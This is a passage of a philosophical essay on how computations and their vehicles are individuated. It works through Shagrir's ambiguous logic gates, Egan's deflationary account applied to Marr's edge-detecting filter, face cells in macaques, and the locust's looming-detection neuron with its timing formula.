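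The case directly supports a more modest conclusion. AND explains the movements just as well as OR explains the sorting, so which description is useful depends on what someone wants explained, and we need not choose one as the device's real computation. Shagrir stipulates that middle outputs encode oranges, but the reason they do matters. If the reason is that oranges regularly cause middle and high outputs, or that some other part of the system treats the two alike, then a causal fact already groups middle with high. A theory of content would also have to explain why both encode "orange", when middle could encode "small orange" and high "large orange". The question about medium and large movements therefore also arises for contents, and the semantic account avoids it here only because the example specifies the answer.

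Shagrir considers the possibility that wide functions and contents always agree. He says we would then have explained content in non-semantic terms, through function, which is compatible with the semantic account. This is a fair defence against the charge that the account depends on something mysterious, but it doesn't support premise 4. If the functional facts were enough to fix the grouping, someone could group the states correctly without knowing anything about representation.

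### Reaching further into the environment

Fresco agrees with Shagrir that receptors and muscles are sometimes not enough to settle which computation a system performs, and he responds by extending the function beyond the organism or machine. On Piccinini's view, the inputs and outputs of a computation are always inside the organism or machine, even when its surroundings help determine which computation it performs. Fresco calls these functions "short-arm". In his own "long-arm" account, the inputs and outputs can include things in the world, such as a seed that an animal sees and then picks up.

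His first example, which he describes as a toy but realistic case, is a brain subsystem that two kinds of rodent share. It receives a hunger signal, carried by the hormone orexin, and a visual signal that food is nearby. When its output is strong enough, the animal looks for food. A hopping mouse has to conserve energy, so it searches only when it is hungry and can see food, and its subsystem computes AND. A golden hamster hoards food in its cheek pouches, so it searches if it is hungry or sees food, and its subsystem computes OR.

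The example doesn't clearly need the long arm. If a hungry mouse stays put and a hungry hamster sets off when neither sees food, something inside the two animals must differ, either in the subsystem or in how the motor system responds to it. A physiologist could find that difference without studying seeds. Fresco anticipates this objection and replies that the visual signals have the function of responding to actual seeds, not to anything that reflects light as a seed does. That may well be true, but replacing the seed with a convincing fake wouldn't change whether the subsystem combines its inputs by AND or by OR.

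Fresco uses his other example to answer the argument from the three-level gate. A howler monkey has low, intermediate or normal levels of orexin, in order of increasing hunger. A nearby tree offers almost nothing, plenty of leaves and a little fruit, or a lot of fruit high in the canopy. The monkey stays on the ground, climbs part of the way or climbs to the top. Fresco says that the system plausibly computes OR, because both climbs count as movement and the monkey stays put only when it isn't hungry and the tree isn't worth climbing. He calls this a partial reply, since one row of the table would have a monkey that isn't hungry climbing halfway up a tree full of fruit, which makes little sense. A bigger worry is that the difference between the two climbs matters a great deal to the monkey, because leaves grow at one height and most ripe fruit at another. It is reasonable to count both climbs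 as movement, but it would also be reasonable to keep all three outcomes apart.

Shagrir doesn't rule out that a function with this reach could work, but he says its defenders have to show that it removes the ambiguity without covertly relying on what the system's states represent.

Three years later, Fresco and colleagues proposed a rule for how far to look. One should begin inside the system, consider its immediate surroundings if that leaves the computation open, and go on to more distant effects only if those also fail to settle it. They base this on how biologists describe a heart, which contracts, thereby pumps blood, and thereby delivers oxygen. All three are functions of the heart, listed from most to least *proximal*. Some computations, they argue, can be settled without looking beyond the system itself.

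Their test case is an imaginary plankton with two light receptors, each of which registers no light, dim light or bright light. The animal swims upward when both inputs are bright, drifts when neither receptor registers light, and moves sideways otherwise. This is the same table as the three-level gate's. If there is food near the surface, swimming up is what matters, so sideways movement is grouped with drifting and the system computes AND. If the animal needs to get away from competitors, any movement will do, so sideways movement is grouped with swimming upward and the system computes OR.

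This is the most direct answer to Shagrir's regress of movements, because it groups the movements by what they achieve for the animal, but it isn't conclusive. The paper describes sideways movement in the food-seeking setting as part of a random exploration, which sounds like a distinct and useful behaviour rather than a kind of drifting. The paper also assumes, in a note, that there is some natural way of sorting an animal's changes of position into movements, and Shagrir would want to know where that sorting comes from.

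They add a variant that is simpler and more useful for identifying vehicles. Suppose the light system feeds two other parts of the plankton. One responds only when the signal is strong enough for upward swimming, and the other responds to anything stronger than the signal for drifting. The first part uses the light system as an AND gate and the second uses it as an OR gate. If both do so at once, the system works as two gates, and no ambiguity remains. The grouping is fixed by the thresholds of the receiving parts, which are physical facts about the plankton. Fresco and colleagues warn that the receiving part might itself be ambiguous, in which case one has to look further.

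Because the proposal relies on functions that come from natural selection, it implies that physically identical systems can differ in what they compute. Shagrir raised the case of a plankton in which the OR-using part arises by chance as an exact duplicate of the evolved one. Fresco and colleagues accept that the light system doesn't then have the function of computing OR, although it may acquire that function if the new part goes on contributing to the animal's survival. They also accept that if some plankton moved to a place where the receiving part ignored the light system's output, the light system would stop computing, with no change in its structure. Readers who find this hard to believe may prefer to rely on what the receiving parts do now rather than on evolutionary history.

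Some philosophers derive content from biological function, so appealing to functions like these might amount to appealing to content. Fresco and colleagues reply that hearts, wings and legs have functions but represent nothing, and that most theories deriving content from function require something more for representation. Kim Sterelny, for example, requires that an organism track the same thing through several cues. The long-arm account has no such requirement. But Fresco grants that on a very liberal theory, such as Ruth Millikan's, the rodents' subsystem would represent food.

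### Two sensors and an arm

In an exchange on the Brains blog about Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation*, Shagrir used a simpler gate. It has two voltage levels, low and high, and its output is low only when both inputs are low. Two sensors on the left and right of an arm's grasping surface feed the gate, and its output controls the arm. In one scenario the arm moves when either sensor is under pressure, and in the other it moves only when both are. Shagrir says that OR explains the arm's behaviour in the first scenario and AND explains it in the second, although the gate is the same. So facts outside the gate must determine which function explains the behaviour, and he thinks these are facts about content. In the OR scenario a high voltage represents pressure, and in the AND scenario a low one does.

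Shagrir uses the example against Egan's view that content about the environment is only a "gloss" on a computational theory, a useful way of talking that isn't part of the theory. He argues that if such content determines which function the gate computes, then the computation is partly a gloss too, but Egan wants computations to be real. If she says instead that a computational theory doesn't distinguish AND from OR, then the mathematical functions central to her account become a gloss.

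Egan answers in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the facts making the difference are causal. How the gate responds to given voltages depends on its internal organisation, which is the same in both scenarios. The scenarios differ in which voltages reach the gate, which is a causal matter. These causal facts may support a representational description, but that description doesn't explain the arm's movement or determine what the gate computes. She says that specifying how the gate behaves for each input voltage leaves nothing about its computational description indeterminate.

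Egan is right that content adds nothing to the explanation of the arm's movement. If the sensors send a low voltage under pressure and the arm moves on a low output, it follows that the arm moves only when both sensors are under pressure. But her claim that nothing remains indeterminate is too strong, since the gate's responses to voltages are compatible with both names. Choosing between the names also requires the wiring of the sensors and the arm, which is outside the gate, and a decision to count pressure and movement as 1. As with the door alarm, Shagrir's contents leave that decision open too.

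This device can't show that content fixes vehicles, because low and high are the same two states in both scenarios and only their labels change. Shagrir mentions in the same post that the grouping of physical states is also indeterminate, but his example doesn't involve that indeterminacy, and Egan's reply doesn't address it separately. Egan's answer would extend to the three-level gate when it drives an arm with a single threshold. If the arm had three positions, she would face Piccinini's choice between accepting a three-valued function and looking beyond the arm.

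### Content, or only something outside the device

The physics of the three-level gate fixes its three-valued table and rules out grouping low with high, but it does not determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. So the master argument does establish that anyone who wants to say the gate computes a particular two-valued function needs a fact from outside the gate. Someone content with the three-valued function needs no such fact, at least while the device has a definite number of levels.

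Premise 4 is not established. Shagrir argues for it largely by eliminating alternatives, but in some versions of the device something other than content could settle the grouping, such as a motor with one threshold or a receiving part that treats middle and high alike. To prove that content is indispensable, he would need a case in which the states' contents group them in a way that no fact about their causes, uses or history does. Such a case will be hard to find if content itself depends on causes, uses or history, as most naturalistic theories of content suppose. The same facts may then settle both the grouping and the content, and whether the grouping counts as semantic will depend on how much more than having a function representation requires.

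## An edge-detecting filter that could serve sight or hearing

The edge detector in David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) comes from a scientific theory of how people see, whereas philosophers designed the logic gates to make a point. Philosophers have argued about the edge detector since the 1980s. Marr describes how a visual system could get from the pattern of light on the retina to a description of the objects in front of it. An early step is to find the places where the light changes sharply, because these often mark the boundaries of objects.

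The input is an image, a grid of light intensities I(x, y). The method that Marr and Ellen Hildreth published in 1980 has three steps:

1. Blur the image. Replace each intensity with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using weights that fall off in a bell-shaped curve called a Gaussian, G. This smooths away fluctuations finer than the width of the curve.
2. Take the Laplacian, written ∇². In one dimension this is the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope is changing. In two dimensions it is the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions.
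3. Mark the zero-crossings, the points where the result changes sign. At an edge the intensity climbs more and more steeply and then levels off, so the second derivative goes from positive to negative in the middle of the climb.

The formula for the first two steps is ∇²G * I(x, y). The asterisk stands for convolution, which slides a pattern of weights across the image and adds up the weighted intensities at each position.

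A single row of eight intensities is enough to follow the procedure. The blur in this example gives each point a weight of one half and each neighbour a quarter. The last line of the table adds the blurred values on either side of a point and subtracts twice the value at the point, which is the discrete version of a second derivative. (The calculation assumes that the row continues unchanged beyond both ends.)

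| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Blurred | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second derivative | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

The sign changes between positions 4 and 5, where the intensity jumps. The blur and the derivative combine into one filter, so the formula can apply ∇² to G instead of to the blurred image. Here the combined filter adds the intensities two places to the left and right, subtracts twice the intensity at the point itself, and divides by four. At position 4 that gives (10 + 50 − 20) / 4 = 10, as in the table.

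### The same filter in the ear

This arithmetic does not depend on light. If the eight numbers were the loudness of a sound at eight neighbouring pitches, the filter would mark the pitch where the sound becomes loud. Egan argues in *How to Think about Mental Content* that Marr's device would compute the same function in an auditory system, in a world where light behaved differently, or in a brain kept alive in a vat. She finds it plausible that every sense has a filter of this kind.

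Not everyone agrees that the filter would perform the same computation in sight and in hearing. Tyler Burge argued in 1986 that theories like Marr's classify visual states partly by what they represent, and that what a visual state represents depends on what in the world normally causes it. He imagined a world with different optical laws, where the patterns in a person's eyes and nervous system are exactly the same as in our world but are caused by different objects. On his view, the visual states there have different contents, so they are different computational states.

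Martin Davies applied similar reasoning to hearing in 1991. He described a component of the visual system, "visex", that computes depth from the small differences between the two eyes' images. In his example, some remote creatures have a physically identical component, "audex", that computes a property of sounds. An audex put in place of a visex would compute depth. Davies concluded that the two are computationally different, because a theory of visex is about components of visual systems and a theory of audex is about components of auditory ones.

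Egan accepts what Burge and Davies say about content but denies that content classifies the computations. In *Individualism, computation and perceptual content* (1992), she argues that theories of perception can attribute environment-dependent contents to states and still classify those states by what is inside the individual, because the states do not have those contents essentially. She also points out that Marr gives the formula ∇²G * I as the description that matters computationally.

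Egan has the better argument about the filter. The formula predicts the filter's output for both light and sound, and calling one filter visual and the other auditory adds only information about where each is installed. This part of the dispute matters little for vehicles, because Burge, Davies and Egan all assume that the identical mechanisms have the same formal structure in both settings.

Shagrir's *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001) questions that assumption. Suppose a receptor in visex produces 0–5 millivolts for one kind of light and 5–10 for another, while the same receptor in audex produces 0–2.5 millivolts for one kind of sound and 2.5–10 for another. A 4-millivolt signal then counts as low in visex but high in audex. As with the three-level gate, moving the boundary can turn an AND gate into an OR gate, so visex and audex could perform different computations though they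 are physically identical.

Shagrir again treats the particular subject matter, light or sound, as irrelevant and considers only which signals go with the same class of things. He calls this aspect of content "formal". Egan asked him why facts about classes should count as content. He replied that they are facts about the structure of what the states represent, and that even if they don't count as content, content still affects the computation, because changing what some of the signals represent would change the classes.

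Shagrir thinks Marr's method relies on content in this way. Marr advised scientists to work out what problem the visual system solves before they study its mechanism, and he compared doing otherwise to "trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers". Burge and Egan take this as advice about how to discover the mechanism. Shagrir suggests that Marr needed the advice because the same neurons implement many algorithms at once, so even someone who could see all of them would have to know the visual task to tell which one is relevant.

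Marr's filter gives this argument little support. Its inputs and outputs vary continuously, and the formula doesn't sort them into high and low. The only division, between positive and negative outputs, comes at the third step. An experimenter could locate it without knowing what the filter is for, because the filter outputs zero when its input is uniform. An auditory system that responded only to values above 8 would group the outputs differently from a visual system that detects changes of sign, but this difference would lie in the circuits that receive the output, where a physiologist could find it.

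Shagrir again argues by elimination that content must make the difference. He sets aside the machinery that connects a module to the world, which leaves only conscious experience and the correlations between neural states and the environment, and he treats both as aspects of content. But a correlation between a voltage and a kind of light is a causal fact, and Egan doesn't accept that it is already a fact about content.

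### Theory and gloss

Egan divides a computational explanation into a *theory proper* and an *intentional gloss*. In her *Brains Blog* precis of *Deflating Mental Representation*, the theory proper includes the mathematical function, the algorithm, the structures the algorithm works on and their realisation in the brain. It also includes an "ecological component", which covers general facts about the organism's normal environment and the correlations between its internal states and things outside it.

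The filter computes the function ∇²G * I. One ecological fact is that when sharp changes in intensity coincide at several widths of blur, they usually correspond to a real boundary in the scene, such as a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. The function explains what the filter does in any environment, and the ecological facts explain why this helps an animal see in ours.

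The gloss is the further claim that certain structures represent edges. Egan calls such contents *cognitive contents*, and she thinks scientists need them to connect the mathematics to the ability Marr set out to explain. That ability is seeing what is where, which people naturally describe in terms of getting things right or wrong. But she denies that cognitive contents are essential to the structures, since the same structures would have different contents, or none, if they served another purpose. She also denies that any natural relation picks out a single content. A frog's brain responds in the same way to flies, to frog food and to small dark moving things. A scientist will mention flies when discussing the frog's place in its environment, frog food when discussing its survival, and small dark moving things when discussing the mechanism that catches the prey.

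Egan illustrates this with a story about a textbook on Visua, a visual mechanism that tracks edges on Earth. Its physical duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently, tracks shadows, which are just as useful there for seeing what is where. A publisher who wants to sell one textbook on both planets asks its author for a single description of what the mechanism represents, and the author invents the word "edgedow" to cover edges and shadows. Readers on Earth dislike the new edition because it needs an appendix to relate edgedows to the questions they wanted answered. Egan takes the story to show that scientists choose contents to suit their audience.

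The story supports a weaker conclusion about the facts that the words describe. Whether the mechanism tracks edges or shadows on a given planet doesn't depend on who reads the textbook. Egan agrees, because she includes such correlations in the theory. She and someone who thinks the mechanism really represents edges disagree about whether tracking something, and using the result in the right way, is enough for representing it.

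Egan's account also explains error without relying on evolutionary history. *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science* (2022), which criticises Karen Neander's theory of content, argues that the mapping from physical states to numbers provides a standard of correctness. If an adding device goes into the states for 57 and 43 and then into the state for 99, it has made a mistake, and if it goes into a state to which the mapping assigns no number, it has malfunctioned. Even when Marr's filter computes its function perfectly, the animal may mistake a shadow for the edge of an object in poor light. Egan says that the mechanism then misrepresents the shadow, but only relative to the task of seeing.

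The gloss is supposed to come after the vehicles have been identified, but Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that neuroscientists can separate the two steps. Neuroscientists have no list of neural vehicles to start from, so they look for signals that correlate with something they take to be the content, such as the appearance of a cue, and then revise their ideas of the signal and the content together. Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that the cue is an experimental variable, which helps to determine content but isn't content itself. She grants that a provisional content can help researchers find a vehicle, but denies that this makes the content essential to it. The distinction between finding a vehicle and saying what it is seems fair, but Egan still needs some other fact that makes a range of neural activity one vehicle. The obvious candidate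 is the causal role of that activity.

### Whether numbers count as content

Egan's theory proper includes mathematical content, so the filter's inputs represent numbers essentially, whatever they represent in the environment. Sprevak directs much of *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation* at this view, arguing that Egan has not shown that there can be computation without representation.

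He is right if we take Egan's words literally, because content about numbers is still content. But she seems to give it little weight. In her precis she writes that there is "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors", because calling them representations is only a consequence of using a particular function to describe the causal organisation. Mathematical content of this kind also cannot fix the vehicles, because it is assigned to vehicles that have already been identified. As Shagrir explains, Egan uses one mapping, the "realization function", to group physical states into vehicles and another, the "interpretation function", to assign mathematical values to those vehicles.

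Other critics doubt that mathematical contents are genuine contents. Philosophers require any theory of content to make contents determinate and natural, and Facchin (2022), in *Troubles with mathematical contents*, argues that mathematical contents are neither. Egan largely grants that they aren't natural. Voltages don't stand in causal relations to numbers, and evolution didn't select them for tracking numbers, so the usual theories of content don't apply. She replies that computational theories have succeeded without any such relation.

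The filter's function is more determinate than a logic gate's. Reversing the sign of every number, so that the inputs become −10 and −50, also reverses the signs of the outputs, but the rule connecting them stays the same because the filter only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. A change of scale does alter the function. If a voltage of v stands for 10 to the power v, adding voltages multiplies the numbers they stand for. The second-derivative step then multiplies the values on either side of a point and divides by the square of the value at the point, so the same device computes a difference on one reading and a ratio on the other. Egan would say that scientists choose a function they already understand and that describes the device well. This is sensible, but it makes the choice partly a matter of convenience, which is what she says about edges. The same voltages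 also count as different on both readings, so the choice between them affects only the labels.

Michael Kirchhoff raises a related worry in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*. He argues that computational models are idealised, so Egan can't be a realist about the vehicles any more than about edges. The brain probably doesn't compute exactly ∇²G * I. Subtracting a wide Gaussian blur from a narrower one gives nearly the same result, and the two would be hard to tell apart by measuring noisy neurons. This is a good reason not to treat one exact function as the essence of a neural mechanism, but a much weaker reason to doubt that there are signals for the function to describe.

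### What cognitive scientists do

One could set aside these questions about essence and ask how scientists classify computations in practice. Vision scientists say that the visual system computes an object's distance from the differences between two images, or its shape from shading. Burge, Christopher Peacocke and Rescorla take such descriptions to support the semantic account. Rescorla relies especially on Bayesian models of perception. These models assign probabilities to hypotheses about shapes and lighting directions, and so identify perceptual states by what they represent.

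Calzavarini and Paternoster (2022) examine this argument in *The semantic view of computation and the argument from the cognitive science practice*. Its obvious weakness is that it infers what computations are from how scientists describe them. Even if every good theory of vision mentions edges, a filter in another sensory system could perform the same computation without having anything to do with edges. Calzavarini and Paternoster think the argument can survive if its defenders limit the conclusion to cognitive science and accept Rescorla's principle that "individuation serves explanation". The question is then which properties are explanatory.

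They distinguish two versions of the conclusion. On the strong version, cognitive science individuates computations by content instead of formal properties, which are neither semantic nor tied to a particular physical material. On the weak version, it uses both. Rescorla defends something close to the strong version. He allows that formal descriptions are useful to engineers, who want a blueprint that ignores irrelevant details of the hardware, but he argues that psychologists are trying to explain a system that already exists. He also doubts that a more general description is always a better explanation. The equations that ecologists use for predators and prey also fit some chemical systems, but this doesn't improve the explanation of the predators.

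Calzavarini and Paternoster reply with the example of divisive normalization, a model from neuroscience in which a neuron's response is divided by a factor that typically includes the summed activity of a pool of neurons. Researchers developed the model for the visual cortex and later applied it to smell and hearing. Its equation doesn't specify what the responses are about or which biological mechanism carries out the division. But it helps explain why neurons in these different systems respond as they do, since the division lets them transmit more information, and it suggests where else to look for the same pattern. Calzavarini and Paternoster conclude that formal descriptions can be explanatory in cognitive science. The strong version therefore fails, and the evidence supports at most the weak one.

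The weak version is plausible, but it doesn't give content any particular role in fixing vehicles. Neuroscientists count normalization in the olfactory system and in the visual cortex as the same operation although the contents differ, and in both cases the vehicles are neural responses. According to Calzavarini and Paternoster, content is needed to link the computation to the ability that scientists want to explain. Egan gives the gloss the same role, so much of the remaining disagreement is about whether providing that link amounts to individuating. Marcin Miłkowski similarly argues, in *The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, that causal and semantic accounts of neural computation don't exclude each other.

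### Face cells and what the brain can decode

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) defends a larger role for content using Egan's own criteria. Egan requires content in the theory proper to be essential, meaning that scientists use it to individuate the states they posit, and naturalistic, meaning that it doesn't depend on what is convenient for scientists. Heemskerk takes the first requirement to mean that a change in content must alter either what the system can do or how it does it.

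The main example is Le Chang and Doris Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques. They marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and used a statistical method to find the 25 dimensions along which the shapes of the faces varied most. Another 25 dimensions described appearance, such as skin texture and colour, so 50 numbers described each face. They found that a face cell's response is roughly a dot product, the sum of the 50 numbers after each is multiplied by a weight specific to that cell. Cells in one group of brain areas mostly responded to shape, and cells in another area mostly responded to appearance. Using the activity of about 200 cells, the researchers could reconstruct with high accuracy the face a monkey was looking at.

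Heemskerk argues that the two types of cell compute the same function, the dot product, so only their content can distinguish them. But the cells have different weights. If a face is described by two numbers, 3 for shape and 2 for appearance, a cell with weights of 4 and 0 gives 12, and a cell with weights of 0 and 4 gives 8. The cells compute different functions of the same input, and Egan can tell them apart without mentioning content. Heemskerk anticipates this reply and says that the weights look arbitrary until we know which features of a face they go with. This is a good reason to think that an explanation of face recognition must connect the numbers to faces. Egan would agree, but she would put the connection in the ecological component.

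Heemskerk's more original proposal is to limit the content of a neural state to what the animal's receptors can pick up and later stages of processing can decode. Lee de-Wit and colleagues complained in 2016 that neuroscientists tend to ask what an experimenter can read from brain activity and not what the rest of the brain can. Two years later, Tijl Grootswagers and colleagues found that only some of the information they could decode was statistically related to behaviour. A change in the content Heemskerk allows is bound to make a difference to the animal. That content also depends on the animal's brain and not on a scientist's choice of words, so it meets Egan's second requirement. By this standard, Chang and Tsao's technical notion of shape is a genuine content of the cells, whereas "face" is only a gloss.

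Heemskerk supports this with a thought experiment in which faces become as flat as mannequins', each face emits a sound, and the cells come to carry information about the sounds. Either the monkey can no longer recognise faces, in which case the system has changed what it can do, or it still can, in which case it must be using a different code. But the receptors and the later stages would have to become sensitive to sound, so the content is not the only thing that changes. Egan's thought experiment changes only the mechanism's surroundings, and Marr's filter goes on computing what it did before.

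Another of Heemskerk's examples bears more directly on vehicles. A neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times a second for blue, but the neurons that receive its signal respond to any rate above 50 as they do to 50. A scientist with an electrode could tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not. Because the brain cannot decode the difference, 50 and 100 spikes a second are the same state for it. But this depends on how the receiving neurons respond, and they would merge the two rates in the same way if the signal were about pitch.

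Heemskerk admits that Chang and Tsao mainly tested what researchers could decode. They hypothesised that the monkey's brain reads the cells in the same simple way, but that still needs testing. So far, we know that the cells carry information about shape, but not that the monkey's brain uses it in the form the researchers recovered.

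## What the locust's looming-detection neuron computes

Physiologists know much more about where a visual signal comes from and where it goes in the locust than in the monkey, where Chang and Tsao could not show how the rest of the brain uses face cells. On each side of the locust's brain, one large neuron fires strongly when an object is about to hit the animal. Physiologists can find this neuron in every locust, record from it for hours and block its inputs with drugs. They also have a formula that describes its output well.

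### The neuron and its connections

The lobula giant movement detector (LGMD) is a neuron in the lobula, the third layer of nerve tissue behind the locust's eye. It responds most strongly to *looming*, the expansion of an object's image on the eye as the object approaches. Gabbiani, Krapp and colleagues (2004), in *Multiplication and stimulus invariance in a looming-sensitive neuron*, describe three fields of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals. The largest field is fan-shaped and receives excitation, which makes the neuron more likely to fire. Moving edges anywhere on the eye trigger this excitation. The two smaller fields receive inhibition, which makes firing less likely. The inhibition grows with the size of the image, and one field responds to sudden darkening and the other to sudden brightening.

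The LGMD drives a second neuron, the descending contralateral movement detector (DCMD), whose axon runs down the nerve cord to the centres that control the legs and wings. Each LGMD spike produces a DCMD spike one or two milliseconds later, and during visual stimulation the DCMD fires only when the LGMD does. Experimenters can therefore count the LGMD's spikes by recording from the DCMD, whose spikes are usually the largest in the nerve cord.

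Locusts escape from approaching objects by jumping or, in flight, by steering away. A restrained locust flexes its leg, presumably to prepare for a jump, about 20 milliseconds after the DCMD's firing rate (the number of spikes per second) peaks. Steering begins when the image is smaller, about 10 degrees across, which is also about the size at which the DCMD's firing rate passes 50 spikes per second. But around 20 other neurons in the lobula also respond to looming, so in 2004 Gabbiani and colleagues claimed only a correlation between the DCMD's activity and escape. *Biophysics of object segmentation in a collision-detecting neuron* (Dewell and Gabbiani, 2018) added more direct evidence. Blocking one type of ion channel, which shapes how the LGMD's dendrites combine their inputs, impaired escape.

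### The angle that precedes the peak

Gabbiani, Krapp and Laurent (1999) reported the main experiments in *Computation of Object Approach by a Wide-Field, Motion-Sensitive Neuron*. They fixed each locust side-on to a monitor 12 centimetres from its right eye and recorded the DCMD's spikes from the cut nerve cord. The monitor showed a dark square growing on a bright background, as if a square 12 to 28 centimetres wide were approaching at 2 to 10 metres per second. In the first series, the image grew from less than 1 degree across to 80 degrees. The locusts saw ten kinds of approach ten times each in shuffled order, with 40 seconds between trials to keep the response from fading with repetition.

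How the image grows depends only on the object's half-size, l, divided by its speed, |v|. A square 12 centimetres wide moving at 2 metres per second has a half-size of 6 centimetres, so the ratio is 30 milliseconds. A square twice as wide moving twice as fast has the same ratio, so both squares cover the same angle on the eye at every moment before collision.

The firing rate typically rose as the image grew, reached a peak and then fell. The peak came earlier for larger or slower objects, and its timing followed a straight line:

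time from peak to collision = α × l/|v| − δ

Here α is the unitless slope of the line, and δ is a delay in milliseconds. In the 15 neurons that Gabbiani and colleagues analysed most fully, the correlation between the two sides was between 0.98 and 1.0.

The line implies that the peak always comes a fixed delay, δ, after the image reaches a particular angular size. At the moment δ before the peak, the time left until collision is α × l/|v|. The object is moving at speed |v|, so its distance from the eye is α × l. The tangent of half the image's angle is the object's half-size divided by this distance, which is l/(α × l) or 1/α, so the angle doesn't depend on the object's size or speed. Gabbiani and colleagues call this angle the angular threshold. It ranged from 15 to 40 degrees across animals, and the delay ranged from 15 to 35 milliseconds. In one neuron, the peak came 27 milliseconds after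 the image reached 24 degrees.

The time of the peak varied from trial to trial, and varied more when l/|v| was large. A fixed error in the angle would have this effect, because the image of a large or slow object takes longer to grow by the same number of degrees. The neuron just mentioned had an error of 3.1 degrees, which amounts to about 6 milliseconds when l/|v| is 10 milliseconds and about 31 when it is 50. In the ten neurons that best fitted this description, the error ranged from 3.1 to 11.9 degrees, or two to six facets of the eye at each edge of the image. Of the other five neurons, three failed a statistical test because of a few outlying trials, and two seem to be real exceptions.

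The timing of the peak was stable when other features of the response changed. Lower contrast between the square and its background reduced the number of spikes, and warming the animal by about 10 degrees Celsius shortened each spike by roughly a third, but neither moved the peak. In later experiments the same relation held for discs, for checkerboard patterns and for approaches from most horizontal directions.

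Claire Rind and Peter Simmons had argued that an earlier version of the result was an artefact of the monitor. They thought that once the square's edges jumped more than 3 degrees between frames, the locust's visual system would stop registering them as moving and the firing would drop. Gabbiani and colleagues found that for approaches with l/|v| of 25 milliseconds, the image was growing by an average of only 0.6 degrees per frame when it reached the threshold size. Slowing the monitor from 200 frames a second to 67 left the timing of the peak unchanged in three animals and shifted it in opposite directions in the other two. The artefact would not produce the straight line either, because a peak set by the size of the jumps would follow a curve that fits the data badly.

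### Why the formula peaks at a fixed angle

In *Elementary computation of object approach by wide-field visual neuron* (1995), Hatsopoulos, Gabbiani and Laurent proposed that the LGMD's firing rate follows a product of two quantities. One is the angular velocity of the image's edge, ψ, which is half the rate at which the whole image grows. The other is an exponential that shrinks as the angular size of the image, θ, increases. The 1999 version is:

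firing rate at time t = g(ψ(t − δ) × exp(−α × θ(t − δ)))

The neuron's activity reflects the image as it was δ earlier. The constant α equals 1/tan(half the threshold angle), and g is an increasing function that converts the product into spikes per second. θ must be in radians (one radian is about 57 degrees).

Early in an approach, the edge speeds up faster than the exponential shrinks, so the product rises. Later the exponential shrinks faster. To find the turning point, write r for l/|v| and τ for the time left until collision. Trigonometry gives

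θ = 2 arctan(r/τ) and ψ = r/(τ² + r²).

A product is largest where its logarithm is largest, and the logarithm here is ln ψ − αθ. As the object approaches, ln ψ grows at the rate 2τ/(τ² + r²) and αθ grows at the rate 2αr/(τ² + r²). The two rates are equal when

τ = αr.

Before that moment τ is greater than αr, so the product is rising, and afterwards it is falling. At the turning point r/τ equals 1/α, so θ = 2 arctan(1/α). This angle doesn't depend on r, so it doesn't depend on the object's size or speed. Because of the delay, firing peaks a time δ later, closer to collision.

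A neuron with a threshold of 25 degrees and a delay of 25 milliseconds has an α of about 4.5, because the tangent of half the threshold, 12.5 degrees, is 0.222. For the 12-centimetre-wide square moving at 2 metres per second, r is 30 milliseconds. The image reaches 25 degrees about 135 milliseconds (4.5 × 30) before collision, when the square is 27 centimetres away. The firing rate peaks 25 milliseconds later, about 110 milliseconds before collision. The table compares this approach with a faster and a slower one.

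| Half-size over speed | Image reaches 25° | Edge velocity at that moment | Firing rate peaks | Image size at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 45 ms before collision | 268° per second | 20 ms before collision | 53° |
| 30 ms | 135 ms before collision | 89° per second | 110 ms before collision | 30° |
| 50 ms | 226 ms before collision | 54° per second | 201 ms before collision | 28° |

The image size at the peak differs from row to row, but the size 25 milliseconds earlier is constant, so the rule appears only when an experimenter allows for the delay. If the ratio is 5 milliseconds, the image reaches the threshold 23 milliseconds before collision and the peak comes about 2 milliseconds after collision, too late to be a warning. Gabbiani and colleagues saw peaks at or after the projected collision for the smallest ratios.

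They also proved a converse. If the firing rate depends only on angular size and edge velocity, reflects both after a fixed delay, and has a peak that follows the straight line whatever a particular neuron's threshold is, then the rate must have the form given above. But the proof leaves g open, and any increasing g gives a peak at the same moment. The timing of the peak therefore can't show that anything in the neuron multiplies. A cell that subtracted αθ from the logarithm of ψ and turned the result into spikes through some other increasing function would peak at the same angle.

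The formula describes the peak of the firing better than its whole course. It requires the same function g for every approach, but in the recordings g was steeper for slow approaches than for fast ones, and in fast approaches the rate after the peak was higher than the formula predicts. When Gabbiani and colleagues let g vary between approaches and between the rise and fall of the firing rate, the fits were satisfactory in 13 of the 15 neurons. For ratios of 5 and 10 milliseconds, the formula did not fit the entire response of any neuron.

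### How a single cell could multiply

A neuron can multiply by adding, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. The product ψ × exp(−αθ) equals exp(ln ψ − αθ), so the proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. The excitation produces a voltage in the dendrites that grows with the logarithm of edge velocity.
2. The inhibition, which grows with image size, subtracts from that voltage.
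3. At the spike initiation zone, where the axon begins, the neuron converts the remaining voltage into a firing rate along a curve close to an exponential.

When Gabbiani, Krapp, Christof Koch and Laurent tested this in *Multiplicative computation in a visual neuron sensitive to looming* (2002), the rival account was that the important inhibition acts earlier, on the cells that feed the LGMD. These cells do inhibit their neighbours, which physiologists call lateral inhibition, while the inhibition that reaches the LGMD directly is feedforward inhibition. The experimenters looked for background patterns that would activate one kind and not the other while a square loomed.

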